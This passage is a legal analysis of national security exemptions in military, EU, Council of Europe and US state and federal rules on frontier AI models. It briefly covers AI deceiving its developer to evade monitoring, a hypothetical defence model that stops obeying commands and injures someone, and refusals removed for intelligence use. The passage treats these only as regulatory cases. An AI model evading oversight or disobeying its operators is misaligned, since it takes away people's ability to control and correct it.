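The 2026 act also orders the Pentagon to develop a standard method for assessing its AI models by June 2027. The method must cover performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles, but Congress set no minimum score. The Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems with it, and developers will have released many new models by then.

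The law defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department, and leaves out systems still in research or testing. This sensibly avoids paperwork for minor tools, but Basumallik and colleagues warn that the threshold may miss cases where a small unit has sole access to the department's most capable model. The number of users is a poor measure of danger when one operator can direct many drones or AI agents.

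Another provision required the creation of a steering committee of senior officials to prepare the Pentagon for advanced AI, including systems that approach or achieve human-level general intelligence. The committee's report to Congress, due on 31 January 2027, must include a policy for managing the risks and a strategy for keeping appropriate human control of decisions. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and needs to meet only once every three months. At the end of June 2026, three months after the deadline for creating it, no public document showed whether it existed.

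A further provision requires security standards for AI contractors and requires the Pentagon to weigh the harm from delay against the risks. Hegseth had already argued in a January 2026 strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Congress can require officials to weigh these risks, but unless it also sets a minimum standard, it can't do much about an official who has already decided the result.

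### The 2027 bills

According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would require that commanders be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and shut them down. The weapons would need fail-safe mechanisms and records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The bill would also put the directive's review process into law and create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

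The same bill would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, restoring a stronger version of a protection that NSPM-11 dropped. It does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. The bill does not oppose autonomous weapons, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The bill relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds. It also keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without fully defining it, and leaves unclear whether the deputy secretary could still waive the review. If a waiver overrode the new minimum, Congress would gain little from the bill.

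The House committee's version is looser. It gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy and requires procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an attack, but it leaves most of the rest to the department. The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before in protest at the war in Iran. The Senate's bill was still the committee version in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' bills.

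Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be outdated within six months. That risk is the best argument for leaving the rules in memoranda, which a president can change quickly. The argument is much stronger against fixed technical requirements than against duties to keep records or to be able to shut a weapon down, because those duties will still make sense after the models change.

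Basumallik and colleagues suggest a compromise in which Congress would write detailed rules that expire after a year or two unless it renews them. Sunset clauses usually limit a government power, but this one would remove limits on the agencies if a distracted Congress failed to act. Expiring safeguards for autonomous weapons would need a transition rule like Section 702's to keep the safeguards in force until Congress voted on replacements.

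## The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

The European Union's AI Act exempts military and intelligence uses of AI, as the general American rules do. The White House wrote separate rules for those uses, but the EU did not. Member states may write their own, though the Act doesn't require them to.

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes "AI systems" used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act's duties on frontier developers, in Articles 53 and 55, apply to general-purpose AI models, which the exclusion doesn't mention. That omission may determine whether the duties still hold when the customer is an intelligence agency.

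### How national security entered the text

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, excluded only systems for military purposes. Within months, governments began widening the exclusion through the Council of the EU.

| Version | Excluded purposes | Is the word "exclusively" there? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Military | Yes |
| Council draft, late 2021 | Military, national security | Yes |
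| Council position, December 2022 | Military, defence, national security | No |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Military | Yes |
| Council compromise, November 2023 | Military, defence | No |
| Final Act, 2024 | Military, defence, national security | Yes |

Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, made the first addition, as the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* records. A Czech draft of October 2022 then clarified that the exemption covered any use of a system as well as its sale, according to Competition Policy International's *EU Council Nears Common Position On AI Act*.

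Parliament refused the Council's wording. In November 2023 Spain, which then held the Council presidency, told the other governments that Parliament seemed to have "no flexibility" on this. Its note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), suggested splitting the clause into one sentence excluding military and defence activities and another protecting the member states' powers over "public security or national security". The final clause left out "public security", which could have covered much ordinary policing.

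The two sides reached a deal on 9 December 2023. An official summary, reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Council of the EU summary of AI Act agreement* (2023), still used the word "exclusively" only for military and defence systems, and mentioned national security only as a power of the member states. Six weeks later, the consolidated text in Schoenherr's *AI Act draft status 21 January 2024* (2024) listed national security among the excluded purposes. Either the summary simplified the deal or the wording changed while officials were finishing the text.

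### What the French documents show

In January 2025, Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann made some of the pressure public in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, which drew on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. On 18 November 2022, France's representative told the others that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". The ambassadors settled the Council's position the same day (Agence Europe, *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*). At a later meeting, eight countries, including Italy, Sweden and Hungary, supported the French view.

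A source on Parliament's side told the reporters that this was one of the toughest battles "and we lost it". That is mostly fair, though the final text restored the word "exclusively", which the Council had deleted. The exclusion France defended used wording that Slovenia had introduced a year earlier.

Watching a protest is normally law enforcement, which the AI Act covers, and few protests could seriously destabilise a country, as the CJEU's definition of national security requires. Maggiore and colleagues therefore overstate the exemption when they warn that police with national security concerns could now freely use AI to watch climate protests. Their worry is better founded in practice, because police can apply the national security label without prior approval. Rosamunde van Brakel, a legal scholar in Brussels, told the reporters that oversight usually starts only after a violation.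 Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, expected the exemptions to have little effect because national constitutions still protect people.

### The same idea in two other laws

Governments had tried similar wording before. In February 2021, four months after the CJEU ruled that EU law covers phone companies' security work, the Council agreed its position on a regulation to replace the ePrivacy Directive. Its text excluded national security and defence activities, even when a private operator carried them out at a public authority's request. Vogiatzoglou describes the AI Act's clause as almost a copy of this exclusion. The ePrivacy Regulation never became law, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

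The other attempt was in the European Media Freedom Act, which limits spyware use against journalists. In 2023 the Council added a paragraph preserving member states' responsibility for national security. Journalists' groups protested, and negotiators removed the paragraph that December, days after the AI Act deal. Of the three laws, only the AI Act ended up with the governments' wording. Spying on reporters had already caused scandals in several countries, which probably made the media law's exemption much harder to defend than one about the scope of a technical regulation.

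### The clause, phrase by phrase

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law and does not affect the member states' national security powers. The article then sets out a more specific exclusion.

The phrase "where and in so far" limits the exclusion to a particular sale or use, so an army's purchase of a translation program does not exempt the program's other sales and uses.

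The phrase "placed on the market, put into service, or used with or without modification" lists alternatives. An intelligence agency can therefore buy an ordinary civilian product and use it outside the Act, with or without altering it, although the Act still covers the product itself.

The AI Act's national security exemption covers AI systems only when they serve that purpose "exclusively", so dual-use products remain subject to the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a company that offers face recognition for both law enforcement and national security.

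Because the exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", it also covers a private firm's work when an intelligence agency hires the firm to run live face recognition in a public square. For the same reason, the agency is not exempt merely for being an intelligence agency. If it used AI to rank applicants for jobs in its canteen, the Act's rules on recruitment software should apply, much as the GDPR applied to the Austrian committee in WK's case.

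In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission adopts the CJEU's definition of national security and notes that it does not include road safety or the running of the courts. The Commission also says the Act covers Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can settle what the Act's national security exemption means.

The clause has no equivalent of a British ministerial certificate. The company or agency initially decides whether its purpose qualifies, and a regulator can disagree only if it finds out. Vogiatzoglou expects national authorities to differ significantly in how they apply the exclusion.

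### When a system changes purpose

A system can move in or out of the Act during its life. Recital 24, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, covers both directions.

Suppose an army lends its face-recognition drones to the police for a weekend to look for a murder suspect. The Act did not apply to the drones while the army used them, but it applies during the loan because the recital includes even temporary use for law enforcement. As the new user, the police must ensure that the system complies, and the European Commission adds that they must verify this before using it. They must also meet the Act's conditions for live face recognition, which generally include approval from a judge or an independent authority.

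The rule is sensible but could be hard to follow. The manufacturer built the drones for an army, so it may never have prepared the documents the Act requires, or the documents may be classified. Police in a hurry would have a reason to call the weekend a national security operation instead.

An agency that starts using a civilian or police system for national security does not have to notify a regulator or record the change.

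### Does the clause conflict with the CJEU's case law?

Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act's national security exclusion conflicts, at least arguably, with EU case law. In 2020 the CJEU held that EU law applies when a state makes a private company do national security work, but Article 2(3) of the Act excludes such work whoever performs it. If the Court's rule comes from the EU treaties, it ranks above the Act and would override the exclusion.

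In a paper endorsed by groups including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law relied on the same ruling to oppose the Slovenian draft. It proposed that any national security exemption leave EU law in force for activities that EU law already covers. It also objected, more practically, that nobody can tell in advance which technology is only for national security. It cited Pegasus, spyware nominally for national security that authorities had allegedly also used and abused in law enforcement.

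The reply is that a legislature may choose the scope of its own regulation. The 2020 ruling depended on the narrow wording of the ePrivacy Directive's exclusion, and the Court had accepted a broader exclusion in its 2006 ruling on airline data. No treaty obliged the EU to regulate AI, so it could presumably regulate only some of it.

The reply is the better argument, at least against striking the clause down. The critics have a stronger case that an exemption from one law isn't an exemption from the others. Vogiatzoglou points out that if a phone company feeds its customers' records into an agency's AI system, EU privacy law still governs what the company does. The CJEU could also read "national security" and "exclusively" strictly.

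Privacy law does little for frontier safety, though. It protects the people whose records go into the model, but it does not require anyone to test whether the model can help build a weapon or evade its operators' control.

### Systems and models

The AI Act treats a model as one part of a system. A developer trains the model, and it becomes a system when someone adds the other components people need to use it, such as a chat window.

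Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, with some relief for open-source ones. The provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their providers must:

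- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator
- protect the model against theft and tampering

Read literally, the national security exclusion does not remove any of these duties. In Holistic AI's *Article 2 Scope*, a copy of the article as amended in 2026, that exclusion covers only "AI systems", while the exclusions for scientific research and pre-market development cover "AI systems or AI models".

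The security clause may omit "models" by accident, since governments drafted it before the Act had a chapter on general-purpose models. The November 2023 note from the Council of the European Union makes an accident less likely. In it, negotiators had added "models" to both research exclusions but left the word out of the security clause, which they also rewrote.

A government's best argument rests on the general sentence at the start of Article 2(3), which protects national security powers without mentioning systems or models. If Article 55 required a company to weaken a model that an intelligence agency needed, the agency's government could plausibly argue that the Act affected those powers. The argument is much weaker against a duty to test the model or send a report to the AI Office, because neither duty stops the agency from using the model. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

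The literal reading also has limits, because the duties begin only when a provider places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it there in the course of a commercial activity. An agency that trains its own model doesn't supply it to anyone, so the duties never begin. The same is true of a model that an American company supplies only to the Pentagon. If a company trains a model for only one European agency, the sale looks like commercial supply, but a government could argue that a secret contract with a single buyer is not part of any market.

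### One model, three versions

Suppose a European company trains a model above the computing threshold and sells it in three versions. The public gets a chatbot. The police get a version that assesses the reliability of evidence. An intelligence agency gets one that the company has trained further on intercepted messages, with some refusals removed so that analysts can ask about explosives.

| Version | Duties on the model | Duties on the finished system |
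|---|---|---|
| Public | Articles 53 and 55 | The Act's bans; telling users that they are dealing with AI; marking generated content |
| Police | Articles 53 and 55 | The Act's bans; from December 2027, high-risk duties such as risk management, logging and human oversight |
| Intelligence only | Articles 53 and 55 for the original model; unsettled for the later changes | None |

Because this use is high-risk, the police force must itself assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using the system. It must also assign trained people to oversee the system.

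Most of the safeguards on the intelligence version come from the rules that apply to the public version. Because the company sells the original model to consumers, it must test that model for systemic risks and secure it against theft, and the agency's version starts from the same model. Training a frontier model is expensive, so a company is unlikely to train a separate one just to avoid Article 55.

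But the most dangerous change in this example, removing the refusals, happens after the original tests. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines that EU Reporter's *Commission publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes as clarifying providers' obligations. The guidelines treat a provider's further training as part of the same model's lifecycle. On that view, the company should reassess the risks after it removes the refusals.

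If the agency's own engineers remove them instead, the company has not changed the model and the agency has not supplied it to the market, so Article 55 probably does not require anyone to test the result. A government could avoid outside scrutiny by buying the ordinary model and altering it on its own computers.

Vogiatzoglou doubts that many companies will build security-only systems, because they might not be profitable. This doubt seemed more plausible in 2024, before eight companies made their agreements with the Pentagon, though European agencies are a smaller market than the Pentagon.

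### When the duties start

The bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025, and the duties on models have applied since 2 August 2025. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026.

The high-risk duties for uses such as policing were due to begin in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including policing and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation amended other paragraphs of Article 2 but did not change the security exclusion.

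As of December 2026, the law treats the police version and the intelligence version more alike than they appear in the table, because the main duties for high-risk systems will not apply for another year. The police must already obey the Act's bans, including the limits on live face recognition.

### What a developer can withhold

Most large Western developers have signed the Act's voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out how to meet Articles 53 and 55. Under its safety chapter, a company sends the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, covering the tests, the risks it found and what it did about them. If the company publishes a summary, it can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would undermine its safety or security measures.

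The AI Office is supposed to get the report without redactions, unless a national security law that binds the company requires them. This is stricter than California's redaction clause, which leaves the decision to the developer.

But the code does not specify which country's law. If an American agency tested a model for its ability to help make biological weapons and classified the results, American secrecy rules could stop the developer from including them in its report to the AI Office. The office would then lack the results it most needed. It could still ask the developer to run its own tests, and the developer would still have to assess the risk.

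The European Union notes in the 2026 amendments that codes like this one have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies with the Act. A company could therefore, in principle, make a redaction that the code allows and still fail to comply with Article 55.

### The opposite worry

Defence specialists have the opposite complaint, that civilian rules will reach the military despite the exclusions. Cheverton (2025) makes this case in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a paper published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. PrimerAI, which sells AI to defence customers, sponsored the paper.

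Cheverton describes three ways this could happen. Civilian rules could shape which products exist for the military to buy. Courts could interpret civilian laws in ways that limit what defence bodies may do, particularly on liability outside combat. The rules could also make defence systems more costly or risky to develop. She gives rules on general-purpose models as one example, because military tools often run on the same models as civilian ones. She also warns that a register of models could help an enemy work out what a military system is built on.

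The mechanism is real, and the three-version example depends on it, but whether it is a problem depends on the duty. A rule requiring developers to remove a capability from every version could deprive an army of something it legitimately needs. A duty to test a model and protect it from theft burdens the army little and gives it a safer product. Cheverton accepts part of this, since she urges defence bodies to support civilian technical standards and to adopt civilian safety tools to save money.

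Her argument and the civil liberties argument are mostly about different duties, so they conflict less than they seem to. The Act's rules on *systems*, which protect people from surveillance and unfair decisions, do not apply to intelligence agencies' use of AI, but its rules on *models* still have some effect there because an agency's supplier usually has civilian customers too.

### The Council of Europe convention and other AI laws

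The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed on the first day. The convention sets general principles, such as transparency and accountability, but has no testing duties like those in Article 55 of the EU AI Act.

Under Article 3 of the Council of Europe convention, a country does not have to apply the convention to AI activities "related to" protecting its national security interests, on the understanding that it respects international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions. The convention also excludes matters of national defence, without that condition.

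"Related to" is much looser than the EU's "exclusively". A database that police and intelligence officers share is plainly related to national security, though it also has other purposes. The condition about human rights restores some protection. Vogiatzoglou notes that the convention's explanatory report lists treaties that still apply, including the European Convention on Human Rights. Those treaties would bind the countries that have joined them anyway, so the condition mainly prevents a government from claiming that the AI convention released it from them.

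Italy has used the freedom the EU Act leaves to member states. Its 2025 AI law excludes national security work by the intelligence services and defence work by the armed forces, but requires these bodies to respect fundamental rights and constitutional freedoms. The government can set the details in a separate regulation, so Italy may end up with a parallel regime, although the executive would write it.

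South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, excludes AI that serves only national defence or national security purposes, provided a presidential decree specifies it. The word "only" resembles the EU's "exclusively", but the decree lets the executive decide how far the exclusion reaches, as India's privacy law does. Even if one government keeps the exclusion narrow, a later one could widen it without asking the legislature.

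The Korean law also lacks the gap between systems and models. Its exclusion covers artificial intelligence in general, while its safety duties apply to AI trained with very large amounts of computing power. If the decree covered a frontier model built only for Korea's intelligence service, the model would be exempt from all those duties. In the EU, the developer of such a model might still have to test it.

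## US state frontier AI laws and federal model testing

Congress has not passed a counterpart to Article 55 of the EU AI Act, so the closest American equivalents are state laws in California, New York and Illinois. They are similar enough to work as a national standard in practice, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. All three laws exempt the federal government.

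In 2026 the federal government began to control the release of frontier models itself, mostly through secret documents and pressure on companies. National security, which usually frees agencies from rules, was now the reason for restricting companies.

### What six words remove

Many of the duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) depend on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

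An analysis from the California State Assembly records that legislators added the exclusion for "Lawful activity of the federal government" by amendment. The exclusion covers risks from the government's activities, which is narrower than excluding every model the government buys. If a military unit lawfully uses a model to shut down an enemy's power grid, the damage falls outside the definition. If the model attacks a different grid against orders, it has evaded its user's control, and the attack is hard to describe as an activity of the federal government. An attack by a thief who stole the model from the developer's servers is also hard to describe that way.

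A company could argue that the exclusion covers anything that goes wrong during a lawful federal operation. But courts must interpret the Act liberally to achieve its purposes, and its findings list loss of control among the dangers. The word "lawful" also limits the exclusion, but only weakly, because California's attorney general would have to show that a secret operation was illegal, and the federal government could withhold the evidence under the state secrets privilege.

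### A model with one customer

Suppose a large developer takes its consumer model, trains it further for a defence agency and removes some refusals so that it can plan cyber operations. The agency runs this version on a classified network, and nobody else has access to it.

Supplying the model to the agency probably counts as deploying it. The main exception covers access whose "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model, but this agency wants to use it.

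The Act requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. The company decides what counts as substantial and must explain how in its published safety framework. Removing a model's refusals to help with hacking ought to qualify, but a company with a loose test might hand over the modified model without writing a new report.

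The report must list basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. This company could probably redact the intended uses and most of the results on national security grounds. It would have to explain the redactions where it could and keep the original, but the Act creates no procedure for an official to compare that original with the published version.

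The redaction clause lets a company black out parts of a report but not skip the report. Section 5(d) could let the company skip it, because the Act does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body. If the agency's contract forbids the company to reveal that this version exists, the company apparently need not publish anything about it.

This may be a larger exemption than the one in the definition. The word "strictly" limits it, so a contract that only makes publication awkward shouldn't count. But the agency and the company write the contract, so they can create the conflict themselves without telling anyone in California. The conflict need not involve secrecy. NSPM-11 requires that no company be able to materially change a system without the government's approval, and a contract with that rule could conflict with a developer's duty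 to apply the safety measures in its own framework.

The clause does preserve every duty that doesn't conflict with the contract. A promise to keep a model confidential doesn't conflict with a duty to assess it. So if the company's framework requires it to test each substantially modified version for loss of control, it must still test the confidential one, even if the public never sees the result.

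### Incidents that fall outside the definition

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The Act lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
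- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The definition that excludes federal activity matters only for incidents involving a catastrophic risk, not for theft of weights or loss of control in which someone gets hurt.

Suppose the defence version is steering drones on a test range when it stops obeying commands, and a drone injures a technician. The developer must report the incident, even though it caused far fewer than 50 casualties and whether or not the exercise was a lawful federal activity. The redaction clause doesn't apply, because it covers only the documents a developer publishes under the transparency section. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description, and it is exempt from public records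 requests.

The duty is weaker when nobody has been hurt yet. If the model only deceives people to escape monitoring, the exclusion for federal activity could again apply. The wording also covers only deception of the developer, so a model that deceived its military operators might not count. These limits are unfortunate because deception without injury is an early warning that would give people time to act.

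The duty to report the drone accident could also fail in practice. The agency would know about the accident before the developer did, and might never tell the developer. If the details were classified, employees who sent them to a state office could be committing a federal crime, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. The duty is most likely to work for accidents on the developer's own premises or in unclassified trials.

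SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. They can report to the state attorney general or to "a federal authority". An employee doing secret work could therefore report to a cleared federal official without sending classified material to the state.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), copies most of the text of California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) followed in July.

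| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Excludes lawful federal activity from "catastrophic risk" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives way to federal contracts | Yes | No such clause | No such clause |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
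| Highest fine for a violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws let a developer redact information to protect national security or to comply with federal law. A contract isn't a federal law, so in New York and Illinois, a secrecy term agreed between the agency and the company would not by itself excuse the company from publishing a report. The company would need a reason allowed under the redaction clause, or a constitutional argument.

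New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while SB 53 has no such express limit, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out. A company that trained a defence version of its model in California and installed it on a base in Virginia could therefore argue that New York's rules don't apply to that version. New York and Illinois also define a "person" as nongovernmental, so an agency that trains its own frontier model is not a "frontier developer" in either state.

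California, New York and Illinois also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's, if state officials have designated it as equivalent. In California, the federal standard doesn't have to require reports to the state, so state officials could stop learning about incidents. New York requires developers to send the state a copy of any report they make to federal authorities. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires comparable independent audits.

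Those audits are Illinois's main addition. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. These are unlikely to reveal much about a model on a classified network.

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an auditor each year to check whether it complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets the unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site or forbid note-taking. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

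That is a sensible way to check redactions without publishing secrets, and the auditor resembles the security-cleared inspector that a hollowed-out duty lacks. But a state can't grant a federal clearance. If the results of tests on the defence version are classified, the auditor can read them only if its staff hold clearances and the agency agrees that they need access. State officials get only the redacted report, so they would have to trust the auditor's judgment about anything secret.

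### How far a state can regulate a federal supplier

The Constitution limits all three laws, whatever their clauses provide. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing a federal bank. A century later, it held that the state could not convict a postal driver for driving without a state licence. Under this principle, called *intergovernmental immunity*, a state can't regulate the federal government's own operations unless Congress allows it, so a state couldn't order the Pentagon to test a model before using it.

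Private contractors get much less protection. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the state required out-of-state suppliers to report the alcohol they shipped to military bases and to label the bottles. The Supreme Court upheld both rules, even though they could raise the military's costs. Under the lead opinion, a state may burden federal suppliers as long as it neither regulates the government directly nor discriminates against the government or those it deals with. In 2022 the Court unanimously struck down a Washington state law that made it easier to claim workers' compensation, because the law applied only to federal contract workers at a nuclear site.

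A state law that treats everyone alike can still fail in court. Also in 2022, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against the state's ban on private detention centres as it applied to immigration detention. The ban formally applied to private companies, but it would have overridden the federal government's decision about how to hold people.

A duty to report on every frontier model, whoever buys it, looks more like North Dakota's liquor shipping reports than California's detention ban. The comparison is imperfect because the Constitution gives states special power over alcohol, and liquor reports would reveal fewer military secrets. The duty to assess models would probably survive a legal challenge too, but a state order barring a company from delivering a model to the Pentagon until the state approved its tests probably would not.

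If that is right, SB 53's contract clause exempts more than the Constitution requires. It may have spared California a lawsuit, but a narrower clause could have deferred to federal secrecy law and kept the duty to report whatever that law allowed.

Congress could settle the matter by overriding the state laws. The White House has proposed this, but its proposal, summarised in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had not become law by July 2026. An earlier executive order required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. The list may help federal lawyers choose which laws to challenge, but a president generally can't repeal a state law by order.

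### A voluntary order, then a compulsory letter

Civilian officials led the early federal testing of frontier models. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, says Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily given the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to their models since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do the same in May 2026, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

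Security agencies took a larger role in model testing after Anthropic announced in April that its new Mythos model had formidable hacking abilities. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models. The order mentions the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, only as a body to consult. The director of the NSA decides which commercial models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", although Congress passed a law in 1987 to keep the agency from setting standards for civilian government computers.

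The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model qualified as covered, and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government would help choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise a licensing requirement, and Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute.

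Ten days later, in a letter on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone. The department used an export-control tool that lets it tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the legal basis was doubtful. One regulation the letter cited concerns military-intelligence users from countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered nearly every foreigner. Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights or code. The department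 has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The department's best reply is that a rival can extract some of a model's abilities through distillation, in which the rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But export rules generally don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as releasing its source code, even though an expert could, with much effort, reconstruct the code from the program.

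A legal technology company sued on 23 June, and Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, so the courts had little time to test the theory. Such cases are also hard to bring because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the main statute used to challenge federal agencies. Plaintiffs generally have to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary. It reports that the apparent trigger was a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards), rather than a formal test or an agreed threshold. The government was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's labeling of the company as a supply-chain risk, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the decision was a safety measure or a punishment.

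On 26 June, OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 at the government's request only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of American politics, largely agrees. They are largely right, since OpenAI formally agreed to wait just after seeing the government shut off a competitor's best models. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous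 model, and wants Congress to create that power, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

### A secret framework and a public accord

Officials finished the framework in the summer but did not publish it. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the president to release it. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) added the commercial objection that the big companies have read the rules but most open-source developers have not.

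Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and later sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the group narrowed its request to four categories, including the framework's text, the documents identifying the government's "trusted partners" and records of its legal authority.

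The government answered on 30 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), officials found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. One record was the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government relied on exemptions for classified information, information protected by another statute, and privileged internal documents.

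The exemption for internal documents looks weak here, because the government shares the framework with companies so that they can follow it. The claim of classification is harder to challenge, because judges usually defer to it. Some of the seven pages may well describe capabilities that the government has reason to hide, but it is less clear why all of the legal authority for the programme should be secret.

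The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more open. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with the president on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

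The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and a White House task force agreed on dates for four of its goals. By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January. Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

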